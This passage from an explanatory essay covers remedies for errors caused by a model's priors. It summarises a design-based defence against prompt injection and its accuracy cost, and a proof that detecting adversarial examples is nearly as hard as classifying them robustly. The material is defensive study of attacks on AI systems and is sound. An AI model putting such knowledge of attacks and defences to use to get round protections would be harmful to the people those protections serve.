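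The remedies instead make the system less useful. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), put a language model inside a system that tracks where each piece of information came from and restricts what the model may do with it. This system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with formal security guarantees, compared with 84% for an unprotected one. The restrictions caused the seven-point loss. The NCSC similarly advises assuming that some attempts will succeed and limiting the damage a misled model can do.

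### Remedies that leave the prior alone

The most direct way to reduce errors caused by a prior is to get better evidence. In the earlier example of one number measured once, with P = N = 1, a second, independent measurement lowers the average squared error from 0.5 to 0.33 and the squared error at t = 4 from 4.25 to 2. This improves estimates of both typical and unusual values without weakening the prior. For a classifier, the second measurement might be a photograph from another angle, though it helps less if an attacker can tamper with both photographs.

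If better evidence isn't available, an observer can decline to answer when the input looks unusual. Suppose the observer in the same example gives no estimate when the measurement is more than 3 from zero. It then declines only about 3% of ordinary inputs but 84% of those with t = 4. If declined inputs count as zero error, the average squared error at t = 4 falls from 4.25 to about 1.2. As long as the prior is correct, declining doesn't make the remaining answers more accurate, because every measurement leaves the same uncertainty about t. Declining protects the observer when the prior doesn't describe the world or when an adversary chooses the inputs.

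Recognising an unusual input is much harder when someone has disguised it. Florian Tramèr showed in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) that solving detection would nearly solve robust classification too. Suppose a classifier with a detector either labels an image correctly or rejects it, even after any change up to size ε, and never rejects an unaltered image. To label an image that someone has changed by up to ε/2, one can search everything within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and use that image's label. The search must succeed because the unaltered original is within range, and the label must be correct because any image found is within ε of the original. The result is a robust classifier that never needs to reject an image changed by up to ε/2, though the search would take an impractical amount of computation.

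That result applies to changes that an opponent tries to hide. Nobody has hidden the dog's fifth leg or the fact that a car wash needs a car, so a system that checks for such oddities before answering can still expect dogs to have four legs when nothing in the picture is out of place.
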